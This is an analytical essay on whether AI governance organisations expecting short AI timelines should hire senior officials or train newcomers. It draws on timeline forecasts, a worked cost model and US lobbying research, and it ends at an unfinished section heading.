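# Short AI timelines and the choice between hiring senior people and training newcomers in AI governance

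## The argument for senior hires and what it assumes

Suppose an AI policy group can afford either to hire a former senior official, who has run a government office and still knows the people there, or to hire and train several recent graduates. The group expects governments and AI companies to make the main decisions about advanced AI within three years. The official could start calling former colleagues in the first week. Each graduate costs less and has a long career ahead, but might spend much of the three years learning the job.

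AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, institutions and company practices under which people build and use AI. Some people in the field do research, for example on what tests a government should require before a company releases a powerful model. Others advise the officials who write the rules, lobby legislators on bills, or work in government themselves. The argument for hiring senior people comes mostly from organisations that worry about catastrophic harm, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon.

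Outside government, philanthropy pays for much of this work. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025); Longview Philanthropy and AISTOF also run funds. Coefficient Giving estimated in October 2025 that philanthropists had spent about 20 times as much on climate in 2023 ($9 billion to $15 billion) as on AI safety and security in 2024, which implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI. Much of the money goes to field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people in a field. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) reports that her team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for AI. The team funds courses, fellowships, university groups and events. An argument against training newcomers is therefore also an argument against a large part of the field's current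 spending.

A timeline is an estimate of how long it will be until AI can do most of the work that people now do, including AI research. People with short timelines think this is likely within about five years. Forecasters set the threshold in different places, so their dates are hard to compare. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, concerns an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One of the three forecasters gave a 60% chance of this by January 2030, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November, the AI Futures Project (2026) published another update, whose title put the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI research by AI itself, in 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord is less sure of an early date. In his March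 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, he gave a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80% interval ran from three to 100 years away.

The decisive window is the period in which people can still make or change the choices that shape the governance of advanced AI, and it can be much shorter than the timeline. Nikola Jurkovic, writing in late 2026, thought superintelligence might arrive around early 2028 if nobody slowed development. But he thought the window for slowing it was only the next six to twelve months, because he expected AI to take over much of AI research during 2027.

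### The premises

Written out, the case for hiring the official goes like this:

1. The decisive window is short, perhaps three years.
2. Influence within it depends on experience, contacts and security clearances (a government's permission to see classified material).
3. People need many years to acquire these.
4. Organisations can hire people who already have them.
5. So an organisation with limited money should spend it on those people and not on training newcomers.

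In this argument, a senior hire is someone with roughly ten or more years of relevant work and the contacts and standing that came with it. A newcomer has little or no policy experience and enters the field through a course, a fellowship or a first job.

The argument for senior hires depends heavily on ramp-up time, the time between recruiting someone and that person doing useful work. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, advises people with some experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, and then to apply for jobs. People at the start of a career might find an entry-level job or a fellowship at once; otherwise the charity suggests one to three years of building skills. Three years would use up the whole window in the example. But 80,000 Hours counts people as experienced from about age 25, and most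 of them are far from being former senior officials. If its figures are right, people with less experience than a senior official but more than a graduate also have a fast route, and a choice between one official and several graduates leaves them out.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 forum post, makes the bolder claim that mid-career professionals could learn what they need about AI safety from perhaps a week of reading and a weekend workshop. The post mainly concerns communications, operations and management, where skills carry over from almost any employer, so it supports premise 4 only for some roles. One reader doubted even that, replying that a short programme might spark an interest, but most people need a good deal of help before they can see a problem differently.

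Even if premises 1 to 4 hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. The group is comparing one senior hire with several newcomers, so it has to estimate how much each person would get done and for how many months. At some length of window, the two plans would produce the same amount of work. Some governance work also doesn't depend on contacts. A good graduate may read a draft bill closely and write a memo about it as well as a former official would.

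Critics of senior hiring raise four objections. Suitable people may be so scarce that the post stays empty, in which case premise 4 fails. One senior salary would also pay for several juniors. Long expertise can make a person's view of a problem rigid (cognitive entrenchment), and a veteran may be slow to learn new rules if AI changes how policy gets made. Finally, recruits with long careers elsewhere may have less mission commitment, which is the priority a person gives to preventing catastrophic harm from AI when it conflicts with other aims. If so, the organisation's work may gradually move away from its founding purpose (mission drift).

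There is also a counter-claim that newcomers become useful quickly. Bergal says that in many cases, including those of some university students, people start doing useful work less than a year after first engaging with the field.

The two plans also depend on each other. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, another forum post from 2026, describes technical AI safety organisations that cannot absorb the talented juniors who apply, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few before the quality of supervision drops. Where mentoring capacity is the limit, an organisation has a reason to hire senior people even on long timelines, since they make the juniors productive. It also has a reason to try mixed staffing, with a few senior leaders and more junior staff, which the five premises do not consider.

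### Ord's argument about timing

The reasoning goes back at least to 2014, when Ord wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* for the Global Priorities Project. He asked when an hour of work against threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential does the most good, and concluded that it is best to build capacity early and do direct work late.

Ord argued for postponing direct work because of what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend a decade on one approach to making AI safe and then learn that AI was not the most serious risk, that policy mattered more than research, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

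Other effects favour an early start. A movement heading the wrong way gains more the sooner it changes course. A person who trains early has more years to use the skills. Movement building can also bring in more workers. Ord wrote that an hour of it could well yield a hundred hours of labour later, until the people who are easiest to reach have joined and growth levels off. He warned that fast growth could also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Work with serial depth also benefits from an early start, because its stages must follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper, and extra people cannot speed it up much. Ord was least certain of this effect, because the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most.

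These effects favoured building capacity in 2014 because human-level AI was expected to be 25 to 35 years away. In the expert survey that Ord's Global Priorities Project essay relied on, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Ord recommended putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and turning more to direct research in the decades after that. The first decade ended in 2024, so the shift towards direct research is due even on his original schedule.

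If the horizon is three years and the rest of the reasoning is unchanged, the considerations that favoured training in 2014 count against it. Growth has hardly any time to compound. A graduate who needs two years of training has 28 useful years left in a thirty-year window but only one in a three-year window. Training twenty people at once still takes two years, and a bigger budget does not shorten that. Nearsightedness largely goes away, because people can already see which bills, agencies and companies are involved.

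Senior hires fit this scheme a little awkwardly. Ord counted political influence among the general-purpose resources worth building early, because people can apply it to whatever turns out to matter. A former official has already built that influence over a career elsewhere, so an organisation can hire the official late and gain influence it didn't have to build. This works only if the influence transfers. Contacts from twenty years in transport policy, for example, may not help much in a dispute about AI.

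### The 2022 debate about movement building

In June 2022, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, debated whether the time for building the field was running out or had already gone. In *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, Chris Leong (2022) imagined a local AI safety group whose organisers need two years to develop good programmes and two more to expand them, and then run the group for five. Members take five years to become capable researchers and do five years of effective research, which brings the total to nineteen years. Leong concluded that the crunch might come soon for technical research but might be now for movement building, and urged people who could do movement building to start.

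In the example, the group takes nineteen years to reach its full potential, but someone who joined in the first year would be a capable researcher after about five. A group founded in mid-2022 could therefore expect its first capable researchers around 2027. The example concerns technical researchers, and policy staff may need more or less time.

Thomas Woodside replied to Leong that short timelines would mean the crunch had already passed. If human-level AI were five years away, he expected movement building among undergraduates "to not matter at all". He added that talking to technology executives, policymakers and established researchers would have a different timeline. Aaron Scher agreed, and thought the crunch for people at graduate level and above could fall within the last five years before such AI arrived. This comes close to the case for senior hires, though Woodside and Scher were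 talking about persuading experienced people, many of whom would be more useful in their present jobs than working for an advocacy group.

Others in the thread questioned the five years of training. One commenter had the impression that many leading safety researchers did good work almost immediately or after about a year. Abby Hoskin asked whether short timelines should push people from community building into direct work. Leong answered that he would favour this more if he were confident that timelines were short, but he put the probability anywhere from 25% to 70%. He also suspected that most of humanity's chance of survival lay in the worlds where AI took longer.

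### Acting on an uncertain window

Leong's answer points to a weakness in premise 1, which is that nobody knows the window is three years. An organisation has to plan for a range of possible timelines. Ord made this the central point of his 2026 essay for Forethought. He listed training promising students in AI governance among the kinds of work that produce results only after some years, and he conceded that shorter-term options beat most such work if only the next three years count. But he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guessed that when someone's best option before allowing for AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for them. He thought people working on the AI transition were probably underrating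 slow work. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he still favoured a balanced portfolio, though he granted that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected.

The size of the discount depends heavily on the forecast. A reader of the forum copy of *Broad Timelines* gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. If full automation is the deadline, a five-year project keeps only half its value. The reader also argued that effort aimed at an early arrival does more good, because an early arrival is riskier and easier to plan for. Work designed for short timelines, the reader added, usually remains useful on long ones, while work designed for long timelines is less useful on short ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, disputes the claim that effort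 aimed at an early arrival does more good. It separates the probability of each timeline from the expected impact of a given strategy if that timeline comes true, and a planner needs both. An organisation could think a three-year window quite likely and still do more good by preparing for a ten-year one.

Newcomers also face a difficulty if AI improves while they train. A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. A later reply in the thread accepted that this applies much less to policy and communications, where much of the work is dealing with other people.

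Very short timelines also weaken the case for hiring senior people. Jurkovic thinks that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results in the next six to twelve months, and would have them press AI companies or the California government for a slowdown, or the federal government if a far more serious incident occurs. An organisation could lose much of that time finding a former official, agreeing terms and waiting for them to start. It might do better to reassign its existing staff.

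## How the time left changes the value of a hire

Whether three years is short enough to favour the former official depends on how much each person produces, how soon they produce it, and how much they cost. The example below uses illustrative numbers. One unit of money is what a trainee costs for a year. One unit of work is what a trainee produces in a year at the rate reached just after training.

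### A worked example

In this example, the group takes six months to find a senior hire, who costs 2.5 a year once employed and produces 3 units of work a year, of which 70%, or 2.1 units, serves the group's mission. The trainee costs 1 a year from the start and produces nothing useful in the first year. Output then starts at 1 unit a year and rises by 0.3 each year to a maximum of 3. The trainee has an 80% chance of staying, so the calculation uses 80% of that output but the full cost.

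Over a window of T years, if T is more than half a year, the senior hire gives:

- useful work = 2.1 × (T − 0.5)
- cost = 2.5 × (T − 0.5)

Dividing the work by the cost gives 0.84 units of work per unit of money, however long the window is.

For the trainee, let u be the number of years since training ended, so that u = T − 1. Until output reaches its ceiling, which takes 6.7 years, the trainee gives:

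- useful work = 0.8 × (u + 0.15u²)
- cost = u + 1

The squared term comes from the yearly rise. Over u years the extra output climbs from zero to 0.3u, so on average it is 0.15u a year. The trainee draws level per unit of money when

0.8 × (u + 0.15u²) = 0.84 × (u + 1),

which gives u ≈ 2.8, or a window of about 3.8 years.

| Window (years) | Senior hire: work | Senior hire: work per unit of money | Trainee: work | Trainee: work per unit of money |
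|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.15 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 0.84 | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 7.35 | 0.84 | 3.48 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 9.45 | 0.84 | 5.12 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 19.95 | 0.84 | 16.27 | 1.63 |

With three years left, the official is the better hire by a modest margin. They would cost 6.25 in total and do 5.25 units of useful work, while the same money spent on trainees would produce about 4.3 units.

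Small changes to the assumptions move the break-even point a long way. If training takes three months, the cost becomes u + 0.25 and the trainee overtakes the senior hire after about 1.75 years. If the senior hire is fully committed to the mission, the 0.84 becomes 1.2 and the trainee needs about 6.2 years to overtake them. Three years falls between these results, so people who agree on a three-year window could still disagree about whom to hire.

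Most of the 3.8 years is spent recovering the cost of training. By about 1.2 years the trainee already produces more per unit of current salary than the senior hire, and the remaining time makes up for the year in which the group paid the trainee and got no useful work in return. An organisation that can recruit juniors trained elsewhere avoids that year. On the same numbers, a junior who is useful from the first day breaks even within about four months.

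The comparison looks very different per post. Suppose a government office has a single adviser's job to fill, and salary is not the constraint. The trainee's yearly output, allowing for the chance of leaving, passes the senior hire's after about 6.4 years, but by then the senior hire is far ahead in total. Once the trainee has reached the ceiling, the two totals are equal when

2.1 × (T − 0.5) = 10.7 + 2.4 × (T − 7.7),

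which happens after about 22 years. With a fully committed senior hire it never happens, since 3 a year is more than 2.4.

The more relevant measure depends on what is scarce. A commenter on Bergal's post expected much more money for AI safety soon from donors connected to the AI company Anthropic, and thought good people and projects would then be harder to find than funds. That would make the per-post comparison more relevant and, if there are too few senior candidates for the posts, would also make training more valuable.

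The example's least realistic feature is probably that it also adds up everyone's work on one scale, since three good memos may not achieve what one call back from a minister's office can.

### Uncertainty about the window and the cost of mentoring

The six-month search doesn't change the senior hire's 0.84, because the group pays no salary while the post is empty. This assumes the group can use the saved money later. If instead it has a fixed yearly budget of 2.5 and loses whatever it doesn't spend, it can have one senior hire or, on average, 2.5 trainees, and the trainees catch up at about three years. If they also need only three months of training, they are ahead in any window long enough to finish the training.

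In this model, uncertainty about the window raises the trainee's expected output. The senior hire's total grows at a steady rate as the window lengthens, while the trainee's grows faster and faster because the added years are ones in which the trainee is more skilled. Suppose the group thinks that one year and five years are equally likely. The average is still three years, so the senior hire's figure is still 0.84 per unit of money. The trainee produces nothing in the short case and 5.12 units in the long one, an average of 2.56 for an average cost of 3. That is 0.85 per unit of money, slightly more than the senior hire's figure and up from 0.69 when the window was certain to be three years.

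This result assumes that work is equally valuable in both cases. Someone who thinks work does more good if AI arrives early would give the one-year case more weight. If work done in that case counts double, the senior hire's average rises to 0.92 and the trainee's stays at 0.85. The choice between them can therefore depend entirely on whether short timelines offer more leverage, a disputed question that Forethought's research note took up.

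The model so far leaves out the time that experienced staff spend on teaching. If each trainee takes up a tenth of a senior colleague's time, and the colleague is as productive as the senior hire, the group loses 0.21 units of useful work a year. The break-even point moves to about 4.1 years if the teaching lasts only for the training year, and to about 5.2 years if it continues throughout. If it takes a fifth of the colleague's time throughout, the break-even point is about 6.7 years. These figures also assume that a colleague has time to spare. If a group has used up its mentoring capacity, another trainee might slow down all the others, and estimates of time lost per trainee would then not be reliable.

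Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the technical AI safety organization Redwood Research, is less worried about the lost time. He told Bergal that direct work and bringing in new people complement each other, and that people doing direct work should spend more of their time helping newcomers.

### How long newcomers take to become useful

Cutting training from a year to three months moved the break-even point by about two years, so it matters a good deal which figure is more accurate. People in the field disagree about how long training takes, and they mostly base their views on their own experience.

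A strategy for university AI safety groups, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, assumed that human safety researchers would be largely obsolete once AI could do 99% of today's fully remote jobs. Field-building therefore had to produce results before then. The strategy advised student organisers to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute meaningfully within two or three years, and to run selective training for them. It also advised organisers who already did useful research to protect their own time.

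The strategy treated governance as the quicker route. It recommended steering technically skilled students towards governance if they couldn't contribute to technical safety within three years, on the grounds that governance had less existing research to absorb and that hardly any meaningful AI regulation existed anywhere. Students could start by answering government requests for comment on proposed policies, which think tanks also spend much of their time doing. This work needs no contacts, though a student may never learn whether an official read the answer.

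A commenter replied that the strategy overstated the advantage of graduate students. The commenter said that people without much experience in AI safety had often produced some of the best work, and that undergraduates would often look more promising over a two-year horizon. Neither side offered data, and the exchange was about technical research, but it shows that a short horizon doesn't automatically favour the person with more years of education.

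The forecast behind the strategy is also dated. It came from Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and gave a 38% chance that AI would reach the 99% mark in 2025 or 2026. AI had not reached it by early December 2026. A student whom a group turned away in early 2025 because training would take too long could by now have had nearly two years of training.

Bergal's 2026 post used survey data to argue for training newcomers. Her argument starts from the way recruiting multiplies a person's work. If someone spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on a problem for the rest of their career, the two of them get nearly twice as much done as one would alone. Short timelines shorten both careers, so recruiting still multiplies the work, but by less, because the friend loses time getting up to speed.

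In 2020 and 2023, Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving surveyed a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed fairly likely to, about what had shaped their careers. The team asked them to name the four most important influences, without suggesting any. In 2023, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named university groups, a fifth named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences.

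These surveys are decent evidence that such programmes change what people work on. They are weaker evidence about the value of a trainee, because they sought out people who were already in the field or looked promising, and would have missed most of those who took a course and then did something else. The published figures also don't give the time between joining a programme and doing useful work.

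The career stories that Bergal collected suggest that estimates of that time differ so much partly because they start counting from different points. Marius Hobbhahn was handed a book about superintelligence in his first week at university, in 2015. He studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, began AI safety research on the side in 2022, joined the mentoring programme MATS in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. His ramp-up took about a year if counted from his first research, but about eight if counted from the book. Catherine Brewer found 80,000 Hours before university, joined a student group, completed two research fellowships and applied for an AI governance job at Open Philanthropy around graduation. Bergal chose people whose work she admired, so their speed is unlikely to be typical.

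Bergal granted that short timelines weaken the case for work with high-school students. She estimated that older people could in many cases become useful in under a year, so she thought most field-building still looked very good on very short timelines. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her that each year the field was somewhat better off because of capacity-building from that year or the one before. If he is right, much of the spending brings benefits within two years, but neither he nor Bergal estimated how many entrants become useful that fast.

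One of Bergal's commenters guessed that half of new entrants may never catch up with AI systems. If half of all trainees never become useful, the break-even point in the worked example moves from 3.8 years to nearly 11.

Another commenter objected that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most comes from helping others understand the situation and what might reduce the danger. Newcomers could also use AI to fill the gaps in their skills. One reply was that people who can't contribute to research have less to offer potential mentors and so get fewer chances to advance. The problem is much smaller in policy work, as a commenter accepted, so the 11-year figure is a poor guide to a policy group's choice. Policy trainees would still be affected somewhat if their first job consists of summarising documents, which AI can do.

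80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* says that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful in AI policy, because the field is small and few people have both technical and policy expertise. That is a careers adviser's impression, and "useful" may mean competent in a junior job. A year seems a reasonable middle estimate for a graduate starting in policy. The three-month figure fits someone who arrives with relevant skills and has a good supervisor.

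### Forecasts and company targets in late 2026

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

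Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had a high degree of access to the company for the assessment. According to Lifland and colleagues' summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters' own model, less than three months old, had put the chance of an AI-driven acceleration that large by November at under 4%, even in its most aggressive version.

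Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters' simple extrapolations from the estimate gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, fitted to METR's figure, gave a median of February 2027. These results are less independent than they look, because most of them start from the same recent speed-up.

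The group's forecasts have also moved quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved slightly further in the same direction. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the forecasters, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all of the forecasters thought one was likely in 2027. If an organisation needs six months to fill a senior post, the forecast behind its decision may therefore change before the person starts.

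In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could choose its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

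People still set the research priorities at OpenAI, and the company's own data show that during the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed at three quarters of complex coding tasks for running models.

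Larger panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that AI experts made in April and May about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median of 2047. An older community forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was in between, with general AI arriving in November 2030 and a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

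The panels have underestimated AI progress in the past, which is a reason to doubt their later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what had happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. For example, most forecasters on the institute's panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in the spring. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months generally took between six and 18. But Todd also noted that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, so the panels may be better at predicting the wider economy than test scores.

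If the window closes when the technology arrives, the better hire depends on which of these dates is right. OpenAI's March 2028 target is about fifteen months away. In the worked example, the senior hire is clearly better over that period, and still slightly better per unit of money if training takes three months. Applying Todd's ratio for company leaders could extend the fifteen months to as many as 45, just short of the break-even point, but this is a stretch because he worked out the ratio from much shorter predictions. The Metaculus date is almost exactly at the break-even point. With the expert panel's dates, the trainee is better by a wide margin.

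The evidence from inside the companies, and the panels' tendency to underestimate progress, justify giving real weight to the possibility that less than two years remain. But the AI Futures Project has changed its estimates quickly, which is a reason to keep some staff who would be useful if there turns out to be more time.

### What today's juniors could still contribute

Policy decisions tend to come in bursts, which complicates an example that counts each year's work equally. 80,000 Hours advises people to prepare for "policy windows", the short periods when a crisis or discovery makes action possible. The US Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When COVID-19 arrived, specialists who had worked on biosecurity for years very quickly became trusted advisers, while someone who moved into the field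 then might have been too late.

If a crisis came in nine months, the senior hire in the example would be at work and the trainee would still be learning. If it came in three years, both would be ready, and trainees hired for the same total salary would be producing about 50% more than the senior hire. An organisation that wants to be prepared for a crisis at an unknown date therefore has a reason to hire both senior people and trainees.

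80,000 Hours generally advises people to build broad experience first, even in jobs that have nothing to do with AI. A congressional intern may spend much of the time answering phones but learns how Congress works and meets people. For someone who expects the most important decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours suggests a short or part-time master's degree instead of a long doctorate or law degree, a fellowship that places people in government quickly, or a congressional staff job, which often requires only a bachelor's degree. It still recommends putting some time into building skills and contacts unless a person is highly confident that human-level AI is fairly likely by 2027. After the November forecasts, more people will meet that condition than when the charity wrote the guide.

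Trainees also matter more if efforts to slow AI succeed. Suppose the group expects a two-year window but sees some chance that governments will agree to a slowdown that extends it to ten years. In the worked example, a chance of about 9% makes the trainee as valuable as the senior hire per unit of money. So someone with very short timelines could favour training people without changing their forecast, because the trainees would be most useful if somebody else's campaign for a slowdown had worked.

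The weakness of this argument is that the group could wait. If a slowdown came after two years, it could start training then, with eight years left, and each trainee would still produce 11.5 units of work, down from 16.3. Meanwhile, it would have spent its money on people who could help bring about the slowdown. Waiting is harder for the field as a whole, because somebody has to keep the courses and student groups going. The 2025 strategy for university groups therefore told organisers to document their work and choose successors even if they expected little time, since finding a successor is much easier than reviving a dead group.

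The Federalist Society, an American network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, shows how much a student organisation can achieve over decades. Law students, mainly at Yale and the University of Chicago, founded it in 1982, when liberal views dominated the leading law schools. The political scientist Steven Teles describes its growth in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). The Society organised debates, where students met one another, sympathetic professors, judges and government lawyers. It took no official positions on legislation and brought no lawsuits.

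The Federalist Society's largest results came long after its founding in 1982. Brett Kavanaugh, who was a member as a law student in the late 1980s, joined the Supreme Court in 2018. By 2020 the Court had a six-to-three conservative majority, and most of those six had ties to the Society. This is only one success, and many student societies from the same period had no lasting influence. Judges also serve for life and vacancies keep arising, so the Society could miss a chance in one decade and get another in the next. A group founded in 2026 and developing at the same pace would reach the equivalent of 2020 in 2064, well after even the expert panel's median date for AI that outperforms most professionals.

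Some of the Federalist Society's founders were useful much sooner. Steven Calabresi and David McIntosh were working for Attorney General Edwin Meese within about five years of starting the Society as students. They had help from established people, including Robert Bork and Antonin Scalia, law professors and later judges who supported the student chapters from the beginning. A sympathetic administration was also looking for young conservative lawyers to hire.

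## What contacts, experience and clearances are worth

The case for hiring the former official assumes that influence depends on things that take years to acquire. Seniority might supply four of them: access to the people who make decisions, knowledge of procedure, credibility, and a security clearance. A senior hire may have only some of these. A former intelligence analyst, for example, may have had a clearance but no contacts in Congress.

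Most of the quantitative evidence is about the US Congress and the people who lobby it. A 1995 law requires lobbying firms to report their clients, fees and lobbyists' names, so researchers can compare lobbyists with different backgrounds.

### Access to people in power

Lobbyists who once worked in the federal government bring in more money than those who didn't. Between 1998 and 2008 they were about 42% of the lobbyists at lobbying firms and generated 56% of the revenue. Their contacts might explain this, but so might their ability or what they learned about how government works. Lobbyists themselves often prefer the last two explanations.

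*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of a lobbyist's contacts from that of ability and knowledge by using a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one thing and leaves the others roughly as they were. The event is a senator leaving office. The day after a senator retires, a lobbyist who used to be the senator's aide is as able as before and knows as much about the Senate, but no longer has a former boss there. If the lobbyist's revenue then falls, the lost connection is the likely reason.

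The method fails if something else affects a lobbyist's business just as their old boss leaves. When a party does badly in an election, for instance, everyone with ties to it may lose business. So the researchers compared these lobbyists with other former aides from the same party and chamber whose old bosses had stayed. The data covered 22 half-yearly rounds of reports and included 88 lobbyists whose senator left.

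When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator saw their revenue fall by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide. Their revenue had not been declining beforehand. It dropped in the first half-year after the senator left and was still 20% lower three years later. The loss was 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for the Appropriations Committee, which controls spending. Lobbyists whose senator had sat on neither showed no detectable loss. Former aides to members of the House of Representatives also showed no detectable loss on average, though those connected to the House's tax-writing committee lost 35%.

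So access, at least to someone powerful, has a commercial value of its own. But lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue after losing what was probably their most important contact. Some of what they kept must have come from other contacts, which the researchers didn't track, and some from skill.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of influence. It reflects what clients were willing to pay, and they may overestimate what a lobbyist's famous former boss can do for them. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that clients got better laws in return. They also left out lobbyists whom companies and nonprofits employ directly, because those lobbyists have no fees to measure. That would exclude a former official on the staff of an AI policy group.

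Contacts among congressional staff matter too. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), the political scientist Joshua McCrain concluded that former aides are worth more as lobbyists mainly because of ties to their old co-workers. In *Cashing In On Connections*, a summary of an earlier draft, he explained that he counted the people who had ever shared a congressional office with a lobbyist and still worked in Congress during the lobbyist's first year of lobbying. Having 128 such contacts instead of 70 was associated with about $155,000 more revenue in a year, or roughly $2,700 per extra contact. This is a correlation, not a natural experiment. McCrain controlled for job title and chamber, but people who make friends easily may be better lobbyists for other reasons.

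### People or subjects

If lobbyists mostly sold knowledge, a health lobbyist would keep working on health policy when a legislator they were connected to moved from a health committee to a defence committee. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, tested this on records of about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to a legislator if they had donated to the legislator's campaign, and as specialists if at least a quarter of their work, by value, was on the same issue in every year they were active.

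When a legislator changed committees, connected lobbyists took up the legislator's new subjects 17% to 77% more often than unconnected ones, depending on the statistical controls. This happened only when the lobbyist and legislator belonged to the same party, and it was more common among lobbyists who weren't specialists.

Lobbying clients paid for both connections and expertise, but they paid more for connections. A contract cost 8–10% more if the team included someone with a relevant connection, and 3–5% more if it included a relevant specialist. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated each lobbyist's individual contribution, specialists earned no premium, while past experience in the White House earned a premium of 12–15%. They also tested whether expertise was worth more when combined with connections and found no sign that it was. This is weak evidence against the idea that a well-connected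 veteran and a knowledgeable junior are worth more together than apart, though lobbying fees differ greatly from the output of a policy group.

When lobbying spending on an issue rose sharply, most of the extra lobbyists were non-specialists, and the specialists' revenue didn't rise. Apparently a lobbyist can learn a new subject quickly or get the knowledge from researchers. This favours the former official, who could learn enough about AI or hire someone who knows it more easily than a graduate could acquire twenty years of contacts. But the data end in 2008 and cover dozens of issues, from farming to defence. Expertise may be scarcer in a field as new and technical as AI.

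### Credibility

Bertrand and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence on credibility, although it is indirect. They started from a result in the theory of communication. A legislator who hears from one lobbyist who wants more regulation and another who wants less learns more than from either alone, because each lobbyist knows the other can expose an exaggeration. If legislators want information from lobbyists and not just favours, they should be more willing to deal with the other party's lobbyists when those lobbyists know the subject well.

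The data fit this prediction. About 17% of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a legislator came from the opposite party, and the share among specialists was nine percentage points higher. The difference was 15 points for Democratic legislators and five for Republicans. But a connection here means a campaign donation, which only suggests whom legislators listened to. Specialists from the opposite party also made up under 8% of the lobbyists connected to a typical legislator, compared with 59% for non-specialists from the legislator's own party.

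A lobbyist could qualify as a specialist by concentrating on one issue, with no minimum number of years. Lobbyists with party backgrounds were slightly less likely to be specialists. If legislators trust people who know a subject, a 27-year-old who has worked only on AI testing may have some credibility that a former official lacks. Rank brings another kind of credibility, since a minister may return a former official's call without knowing what it is about, but the lobbying data don't isolate that effect.

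### Knowledge of procedure

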